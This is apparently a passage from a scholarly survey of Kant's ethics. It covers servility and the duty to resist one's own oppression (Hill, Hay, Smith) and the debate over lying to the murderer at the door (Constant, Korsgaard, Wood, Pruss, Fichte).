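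It is hard to say how this wife lacks autonomy, in the ordinary sense of governing her own life. If autonomy means that a person's real self is in charge, she may have it. She may have reflected on her role and identify with it completely, and she may have learned her values the same way other people learn theirs. Some philosophers answer that she isn't autonomous because her values are false. Garnett replies that having true values and governing oneself are two different goods.

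On Garnett's own account, a deferential person treats someone else's desires as weighty reasons, whatever those desires are for. When the husband wants to invite his boss to dinner, the wife counts his wanting it as the reason, and she would give it the same weight if he wanted to invite somebody else. Garnett calls this a form of rule by another person. He accepts that she may choose such a life autonomously, but holds that the life she chooses contains less autonomy. Similarly, a recruit may join the army freely, but her officers then decide when she gets up. Garnett calls such lives "ghost-written".

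This shows what a knowing wife loses, but not that she breaks a duty. Garnett himself says only that her life can be criticized as less good. The moral problem is easier to see when her husband wants something wrong. If he tells her to dismiss the cleaner without pay, a wife who gives his wishes great weight whatever they are may help him cheat the cleaner.

Hill's account is more permissive towards a wife who understands that she may refuse. If she values that freedom and would use it when her husband asked too much, she is not servile, although an observer might not be able to tell. Kant would at least insist that she keep the power to stop deferring. He says that a serf who surrendered himself to his master's beneficence would be guilty of "the greatest throwing away of one's humanity", however well the master looked after him.

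### A duty to resist one's own oppression

Carol Hay goes further than Hill and argues that oppressed people have a duty to themselves to resist. Her first example comes from Bengal in 1944, the year after the great famine. In a survey, 45.6% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", although the widows tended to be in particularly poor health. The economist Amartya Sen's explanation is that the women had absorbed the idea that their interests mattered less than men's. Hay admits that other explanations are possible, but she thinks that if Sen's is right, an unjust society terribly wronged these women, and they also wronged themselves by accepting starvation.

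Hill is mainly concerned with the attitude people should have towards their rational nature. Hay thinks they must also protect it, because oppression can harm the ability to reason. A girl who gets too little food or schooling may never fully develop that ability. A woman whose family does everything for her may lose the ability to work things out for herself, and one who believes that good things are not for people like her may stop wanting them. Hay also thinks oppression weakens people's will and encourages them to deceive themselves. Her argument fits the wife in Hill's example well. After twenty years of wearing what her husband likes and seeing his friends, she may no longer be able to say what she herself wants, and being content does not restore that ability.

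Hay says she departs from many interpretations of Kant by treating practical reason as an ordinary human capacity that can be damaged. She also has to answer philosophers who think oppressed people often understand society better than their oppressors do. Hay accepts that they sometimes do, but denies that this advantage is automatic, since poor education and other deprivations can also limit what people know.

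The duty is imperfect, so people can choose how to resist. They can protest, refuse to follow a demeaning custom or, when anything else would be dangerous, resist only in their own minds. A Bengali widow who demanded more food might have risked a beating or expulsion from her community, but she could still tell herself that she deserved to eat as much as anyone.

It is often hard to know whether someone is resisting inwardly. Hay discusses an incident at the Illinois State Fair described by the American writer David Foster Wallace. The men running a ride stopped it while Wallace's friend was hanging upside down, so that her dress fell over her head and they could stare at her. She told Wallace that the ride had been fun and that she would not let such men stop her enjoying herself. She may have been refusing to let them humiliate her, or she may have accepted that men behave like this. Hay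 thinks that even the woman could be mistaken about which it was, and that people should therefore resist openly when they safely can.

Oppressed people may not have to resist every time. Hay compares oppression to water dripping on a stone, where no single drop does visible damage but many together wear the stone away. This suggests that a person could occasionally let an insult pass. But Hay allows very few exceptions, because inward resistance is nearly always possible and she thinks it is hard to justify giving up self-respect even once.

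### Whether the duty blames victims

Many readers will feel that Hay puts the burden on the wrong people. She replies that someone can fail in a duty without being to blame. Hay excuses a woman who, through no fault of her own, does not know she is oppressed, but says she still had the duty.

In *The Morality of Resisting Oppression*, Smith finds this answer inadequate. She compares a wealthy, educated Western woman who ignores six wolf-whistling builders after dark with a poor woman in rural India who depends on men and cannot recognise that her situation is unjust. On Hay's account, the first woman fulfils her duty to resist oppression by inwardly condemning the builders, while the second fails to fulfil it because of what oppression has done to her. Smith objects that nobody can have a duty she is unable to fulfil, and Kant agrees that "ought" implies "can".

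Smith also thinks Hay gets the direction of duties to oneself wrong. These duties concern how I treat myself. When someone harasses me in the street, he is the one failing to respect my humanity, and I can keep my self-respect while ignoring him. Finally, Hay accepts that the duty to resist may be unfair to victims, but Smith argues that an unfair obligation makes no sense. She imagines a woman deciding whether to testify against a man who abused her. The woman has strong reasons to testify, but also reasons to protect herself from further harm. Smith thinks we should weigh all these reasons before we say that anyone has a duty. She concludes that victims have moral reasons to resist, which other reasons can defeat, and that they should have a say in how to respond.

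Hay and Smith may disagree less than they seem to. *Other-Regarding Aspects of the Duty of Self-Respect* (Vasanthakumar 2023) describes Hay's duty as one that considerations such as the burden of fulfilling it can defeat, and that does not remove other people's duties to oppose harassment. Kant says that duties cannot conflict but grounds of obligation can (6:224), and Smith's reasons resemble these grounds. Smith's objection about ability is harder to answer, and Hay would do better to say that a woman who cannot recognise her oppression has no duty to resist it. We can still say that something has gone wrong. Hill holds that servility is objectionable at least in the sense that we should discourage it and reform the conditions that encourage it, whether or not we blame the servile person.

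In *Victims' Reasons and Responses in the Face of Oppression* (2021), Vasanthakumar argues that self-respect gives victims a reason to reject their oppression, while justice gives them a reason to resist it. The wife could reject the idea that she is her husband's inferior without campaigning against it. If she ought to do more, she may owe this to others. Straumanis argued in 1984 that a woman owes resistance to other women and not to herself. Terlazzo, in *Do we have a duty to resist oppression that benefits us?*, accepts that going along with oppression can serve a victim's real long-term interest, but argues that the victim may still have a duty to resist, which is a duty to benefit others. This would explain why a wife who gains from deferring might still have to stop, but it would not show that she wrongs herself by deferring.

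### Kant's list and his time

Some of Kant's commands are hard to defend. He tells people to be thrifty so they don't become destitute, and says that complaining and even crying out in bodily pain are unworthy of them. He thinks kneeling, even to show reverence for heavenly things, is beneath human dignity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes "falling into poverty" in its summary of what he means by servility.

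A person can become poor through a bad harvest without thinking less of himself. Kant says elsewhere that the needy often owe their poverty to unjust government, and that everyone has a duty to help them. If accepting help were degrading, people could fulfil that duty only by degrading someone else. His advice makes more sense as a warning against depending on people who may demand submission in return. In that case, thrift helps a person avoid servility, but poverty is not itself servile. The meaning of a gesture also depends on custom. Where bowing is a greeting, two people who bow to each other acknowledge each other as equals.

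Kant's views on women are a more serious problem. He held that a husband's legal authority over his wife is compatible with their natural equality if it rests only on his superior ability to promote the household's interests (6:279). He also classed all women as citizens unfit to vote (6:314). He might therefore have approved of much that troubles Hill about the wife. But Hill relies on Kant's claim that all persons have equal dignity, and that claim is a good reason to reject what Kant says about marriage.

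Kant's list also leaves unclear how people should respond when others violate their rights. He tells them not to put up with it, but also not to whimper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar dispute between two Black American leaders, W. E. B. Du Bois and Booker T. Washington. Du Bois recommended protest as an expression of self-respect, while Washington thought it servile to plead for sympathy instead of waiting until one could solve the problem oneself. The philosopher Bernard Boxill sides with Du Bois and defends protest even when it has no hope of success. His view fits Kant's principle better than Kant's dislike of complaining does, because to protest is to claim a right rather than ask for a favour.

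### Claiming a benefit and refusing a profit

Suppose the wife and her husband sell a flat they own jointly, and he assumes all the money is his. She has no use for her half and would gladly let him have it. If she says nothing because she thinks a wife has no claim to money, she accepts that her ownership does not count. Self-respect may then require her to claim a benefit she is willing to forgo. Once they both recognise that half the money is hers, she can give it to him. The duty does not rest on her benefit, since she can fulfil it and end up no richer.

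This duty does not depend on the husband being selfish. If he never asked his wife to defer to him and would prefer her to argue, nobody would be exploiting her, but she would still have too low an opinion of her own standing. In her 2013 book *Kantianism, Liberalism, and Feminism*, Hay argues that feminists need duties to oneself to explain properly what is wrong with norms of female self-sacrifice. Critics could explain what is wrong in most real cases by pointing to who benefits from the sacrifice, but that would not explain what is wrong in this one.

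The duty of self-respect can also require someone to refuse a profit. Suppose a rich woman offers her nephew £50,000 to tell the family every Christmas that he counts for less than his cousins. He is already comfortably off, nobody is deceiving him, and he doesn't much mind an unpleasant minute each year. Kant would say that he may not accept, because he would be belittling his own moral worth to win her favour. Kant does not object to earning money by humble work. A cleaner who scrubs the aunt's floors sells her labour at its market price without admitting that she is the aunt's inferior, and an actor can grovel on stage without saying anything about himself.

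The nephew might answer that he doesn't believe what he says. This makes him less like the wife in Hill's example, who may believe that she matters less than her husband. But he would still be denying his equal status publicly and needlessly. If he had to say the same words to get food for his children, he would be closer to the Bengali widows, and the inward resistance Hay describes might be all that anyone could ask of him.

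## The murderer at the door and the ban on lying

The nephew who belittles himself every Christmas says something he does not believe to get money. Kant objects to untruthfulness even when the motive is far better. In his most notorious example, a man fleeing a murderer hides in a friend's house. The murderer asks the friend whether the man is inside, and Kant says the friend must not lie.

The example came from the French writer and politician Benjamin Constant (1767–1830). In a pamphlet of 1796, Constant argued that society would be impossible if the duty to tell the truth held unconditionally. As proof, he cited a "German philosopher" who thought it would be a crime to lie to the murderer. His translator identified the philosopher as Kant. According to Timmermann, Kant had never defended this view in print but now accepted it as his own.

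Similar cases are much older than Kant's. Augustine (354–430) told of a bishop named Firmus, who was hiding a man from the emperor's officers and, even under torture, would neither lie nor betray him. Augustine saw that silence can give a person away if the officers ask about a particular place. He suggested answering, "I know where he is but I will never point it out." Kant rules out such answers by supposing that the householder must say yes or no.

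### Kant's reply to Constant

Constant thought that a person has a duty only where someone else has a corresponding right. He held that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others, so the householder has no duty to tell the murderer the truth and may lie.

Kant answered in a short 1797 essay, *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*, which most scholars now call "On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy" (8:425–430). He begins by distinguishing truth from truthfulness, which means saying what one believes. A householder who says his friend is in the cellar is truthful if he believes it, even if the friend has just climbed out of a window.

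Kant agrees with Constant that a lie would not wrong the murderer, who has no right to force an answer. But he thinks the lie would wrong humanity in general (8:426). The liar does what he can to make people stop believing declarations, and without that belief, all rights based on contracts would lose their force.

Telling the truth may get the friend killed. Kant replies that harming someone is different from wronging him (8:428). If the murderer finds the friend, the householder's truthful answer has harmed the friend by accident. But the householder has not wronged him, because nobody has a right to demand that others lie for his benefit.

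Kant even argues that a court could hold the liar responsible if the lie leads to the friend's death (8:427). Suppose the householder says that his friend is out, and the friend really has slipped away unnoticed. The murderer leaves, meets the friend in the street and kills him. If the householder had told the truth as he knew it, neighbours might have caught the murderer while he was searching the house. Kant thinks a court could not hold a truthful householder responsible, whatever happened.

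Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, suggests that this difference arises because someone who tells the truth leaves other people to decide what to do with it, whereas a liar tries to control the outcome and so makes it his own. This explains why a liar bears some responsibility for what follows, but not why a truthful householder bears none when he knows what the murderer will do with his answer.

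### A duty of right

Kant's essay concerns a duty of right. Duties of right protect people's freedom to act in the world, and others may in principle enforce them. They do not concern motives or character. In a footnote, Kant sets aside the ethical principle that untruthfulness violates a duty to oneself.

Within the sphere of right, Kant tolerates most lies. He says we may tell people things whether they are true or not, since it is up to them whether to believe us (6:238). Varden (2010) explains that a lie wrongs a particular person only if it takes something from him, as fraud takes his money and slander his good name. On her reading, the householder's lie is wrong in another way, because people could not deal with one another by agreement if lying were generally allowed. But she thinks the law can punish this general wrong only when someone lies to a public authority or as its representative.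 She adds that the Nazis were not a public authority in Kant's sense, so people who hid Jews had no duty of this kind to tell Nazi officers the truth.

In *Kant and the right to lie*, Wood (2011) narrows the ban further by arguing that "declaration" is a technical term for a statement others are entitled to rely on, such as testimony under oath or a promise in a contract. A stranger who wants to kill someone can hardly demand a declaration, so telling him something false would not normally violate a duty of right. Wood thinks Kant's mistake was to accept Constant's example.

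Wood suggests a better example. A prosecutor asks a witness a question, and the witness knows that a truthful answer will help convict an innocent friend. If witnesses swore to tell the truth unless they thought a lie would lead to a fairer verdict, nobody could rely on their testimony. Wood concludes that the witness should tell the truth unless the trial is a sham.

This is a good argument about courts, but Kant shows no doubt that his principle fits when he applies it to the murderer. Timmermann takes "declaration" more broadly to mean any statement in which a speaker reveals what he thinks. If he is right, the ban does cover the householder, and Kant's argument about contracts looks weak. Even if everyone knew that people lied to murderers, a bank's customers would have no reason to distrust its contracts. Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, calls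 the argument "woefully inadequate" and traces it to a pamphlet that the theologian Johann David Michaelis published in 1750.

### Lying as a wrong to oneself

In the Doctrine of Virtue (6:429–431), Kant argues that a liar violates a duty to himself. He thinks the usual complaint, that lies harm others, misses what is distinctive about lying, because a person who avoids lies only to spare others harm is following a duty of benevolence, not of truthfulness (6:403). Also, if lies were wrong only because they harm others, harmless lies would not be wrong.

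Harm to the liar does not explain the duty either. Kant calls it a mistake in prudence when a liar ruins his own reputation. So a man who lies successfully all his life and benefits from it still fails in his duty to himself.

Kant's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The natural purpose of a person's power of speech is to communicate his thoughts.
2. A liar deliberately uses this power to convey the opposite of what he thinks.
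3. He therefore uses himself as a mere means, a kind of "speaking machine" (6:430), for an end that conflicts with the purpose of speech.
4. In doing so he gives up his dignity as a person and becomes only the deceptive appearance of one.

The first step has the same weakness as Kant's claim about the purpose of self-love. People also use speech to tell stories, act in plays and be polite. Kant himself observes that nobody is fooled by "your obedient servant" at the end of a letter. He could say that an actor doesn't claim to be expressing his own thoughts, so he doesn't misuse his speech. But if speech has several proper uses, we need a reason why protecting a friend isn't one of them. The comparison with a machine doesn't provide one, since a householder who thinks about what he ought to do and decides to lie is using his own reason to direct his speech.

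Bacin (2013), in *The Perfect Duty to Oneself Merely as a Moral Being*, thinks Kant's main argument rests instead on what Kant calls the inner lie. In Kant's religious examples, one man persuades himself that he believes in a divine judge because the belief might prove useful, and another mistakes his fear of punishment for reverence. Most readers take an inner lie to be self-deception, as opposed to deceiving others. Bacin argues that for Kant every lie involves insincerity before one's own conscience, because the liar acts on a maxim he cannot admit to and pretends to have a better one.

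This would explain why Kant regards lying as so serious. All our other duties depend on our judging our own maxims honestly, and someone who gets used to disguising them can excuse anything. A minister who lies to save his career may tell himself that he is doing it for the country. But the householder can truthfully tell himself, "I am lying so that this man will not kill my friend," so he hides his maxim only from the murderer, not from himself. Bacin also says that, on Kant's view, a permissible act rests on a different maxim and so doesn't count as lying. That keeps the ban absolute, but we still have to decide whether what the householder says is a lie.

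### The universal law formula and the disguised murderer

Korsgaard tests the case under both main formulas. Most lies, like the lying promise, fail the universal law test because they work only if people are generally honest. She thinks the lie to the murderer is different if he hides his intentions, for example by saying he is an old school friend who happens to be in town. If everyone lied to murderers, he would know this, but he would not expect the householder to lie, because he believes the householder takes him for a school friend. The lie would therefore still work, so the householder's maxim passes the test.

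*Kantian Maxims and Lying* (Pruss, 2000) replies that Korsgaard has tested the wrong maxim. The householder wants to lie to murderers, not to people he *believes* are murderers. If it were a law of nature that people lied to murderers, this murderer could work out that the householder would lie to him, and the lie would fail. Pruss compares the householder to a philanthropist who wants to fund good scientific research. Telling her that a project is worthless helps her, because she does not merely want to fund whatever she thinks is good.

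Pruss is right about what the philanthropist wants. But his argument requires a world in which people lie even to murderers they cannot recognise, because nature makes them do it. A person can act on a maxim of lying to murderers only if he believes he has met one. Kant includes a similar belief in the lying borrower's maxim, which begins with the borrower believing that he needs money. Korsgaard's version therefore seems closer to the test as Kant uses it.

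Korsgaard accepts that her argument does not cover a murderer who announces his intentions. In older versions of the story, the murderer usually arrives with a drawn sword and makes no secret of his plans. Timmermann asks why we should be free to lie to a deceitful murderer but not to an honest one. Korsgaard says that the householder should refuse to answer an honest murderer, and may lie in self-defence if the murderer forces him to answer.

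The argument also permits too much. Korsgaard imagines a philanthropist who pretends to conduct a survey to find people who deserve his money. You know what he is doing and could get some of it by lying. He does not know that you know, so this lie would also work if everyone told it. Korsgaard accepts that the lie is permissible, though she thinks there is no moral reason to tell it, since Kant recognises no duty to promote one's own happiness. Yet someone who lies to get money meant for others looks much like the lying borrower. The test permits this lie as well as the lie to the murderer because it considers what the deceiver knows, not whether he intends to kill someone or give money away.

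### The humanity formula and two levels of morality

Korsgaard thinks the humanity formula makes every lie wrong, because the person deceived cannot agree to it, just as the lender could not agree to the borrower's plan. The liar manipulates the other person's reason as if it were a machine. This applies to the murderer too, since he is still a person however badly he behaves. Korsgaard finds an attractive ideal behind Kant's strictness, in which people give one another the facts and let each other decide.

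The murderer does not share this ideal, however, and is using the householder's honesty as a tool. Korsgaard thinks the householder therefore has two reasons to lie. He has a duty to help his friend, and self-respect requires him not to let his honesty be used for evil, which he owes to the humanity in his own person. She connects this second reason with Kant's command not to let others trample on our rights (6:436). In his lectures of the 1770s, Kant had called a lie in such circumstances "a weapon of defense" (27:448). Korsgaard thus defends the lie partly by appeal to a duty to oneself, the kind of duty that forbids it in the Doctrine of Virtue.

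Korsgaard borrows a distinction from John Rawls to explain how a lie can fall short of the ideal and still be right. His ideal theory describes a just society on the assumption that everyone complies with its principles, and his non-ideal theory deals with what to do when people don't comply. Korsgaard proposes a similar division within Kant's ethics. In ordinary life, we should live up to the humanity formula. When living up to it would make us tools of evil, the formula becomes a goal to work towards, and we may depart from it. But we must always obey the universal law formula, because nothing can justify our doing what others in the same circumstances could not also do.

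Korsgaard's model is Kant's view of war. He regards peace as the goal but does not expect a country to let its enemies overrun it, and he sets out rules for fighting that keep peace possible. Her theory also explains why a decent person might regret a lie that was clearly right. She avoids saying that we may lie whenever the truth would have very bad consequences, because that view would have to explain why slightly bad consequences are not enough.

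Nisenbaum (2025), in *Getting at the Root of Evil*, observes that this significantly revises Kant's views. Kant presents the humanity formula as a categorical imperative, and never suggests that its authority depends on how other people behave. A more practical difficulty is that Korsgaard makes the universal law formula the final limit on what we may do, although she admits that it does not rule out killing from hatred. Suppose the householder could make the murderer leave by torturing the murderer's child. The humanity formula makes it clear why he must not, but Korsgaard relaxes this formula when we deal with evil. She can reply that we can still use it to judge which departures are worst, but for that we would need the priority rules that she only sketches.

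### Refusing to answer

In his *System of Ethics* (1798), the German philosopher J. G. Fichte (1762–1814) agreed with Kant that we may not lie to the murderer, but he did not think that we have to help him. In Fichte's view, the householder should say that he owes the murderer no answer, tell him to give up his plan, and warn him that he will otherwise defend the victim. Fichte suspected that philosophers who see no alternative to lying are really afraid for their own lives.

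Nisenbaum defends this response, with some reservations. She explains that Fichte thought everyone has a duty to help others become fully rational, and that people do evil because they have not reflected enough on their duty. By confronting the murderer, the householder gives him a chance to reflect on his duty.

Fichte's suspicion has some force, since a lie may protect the householder as well as his friend. But a frail man who confronts an armed one may only be killed along with his friend, and many murderers have already thought carefully about what they are doing. Fichte also does not answer Kant's question, because he lets the householder avoid saying yes or no.

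Tamar Schapiro's approach covers more cases. As Wood reports it, she argued in 2003 that a duty that depends on a practice between people may lapse if one side's misconduct has made the practice a sham. People normally tell each other the truth as part of a relationship of mutual trust. The murderer has already abandoned that relationship, whether he lies or threatens with a sword, so he cannot expect the householder to uphold it. The philanthropist with his survey has been sly, but has hardly abandoned the relationship. Kant would not accept this argument, because he thinks truthfulness is a duty to everyone and not only to the person who asks.

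### Where the strictness comes from

If Korsgaard is right about both formulas, the universal law formula permits this lie and the humanity formula forbids it, which refutes even the modest claim that they always yield the same duties. She still thinks they are closely related, because anyone who violates the universal law formula treats his own reasons as weightier than the same reasons in other people, and so fails to respect their humanity. But he can violate the humanity formula without violating the universal law formula, so the humanity formula is stricter.

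There are two ways to preserve the agreement between the formulas. If Pruss is right, both forbid the lie. Alternatively, both might permit it, if the humanity formula allows people to defend themselves and others. The second option is more promising because Kant accepts that we may use force against an unjust attacker (6:235), although an attacker cannot agree to that force any more than to a lie. If the householder may knock the murderer down, the murderer's inability to agree cannot by itself show that lying to him is forbidden.

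Kant therefore needs a separate reason for thinking that lying is worse than force, and he appeals to the purpose of speech and the corruption of conscience. The idea of a categorical imperative does not supply this reason, because "Never lie, except to prevent a murder" is as categorical as "Never lie". Neither rule depends on what the speaker wants. Kant's absolute ban depends on his further claims about contracts, speech or conscience, and none of them clearly applies to the householder.

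Wood suggests that Kant may have had a practical reason for stating the ban so strongly. People who learn that a rule has exceptions tend to find one whenever they need it, and Kant warned against telling children that some lies are necessary, because they would soon treat the smallest excuse as a necessity. On this view, Kant's statements are partly exaggerated for effect. Timmermann objects that Kant would then have been lying about lying, in order to prevent more lies.
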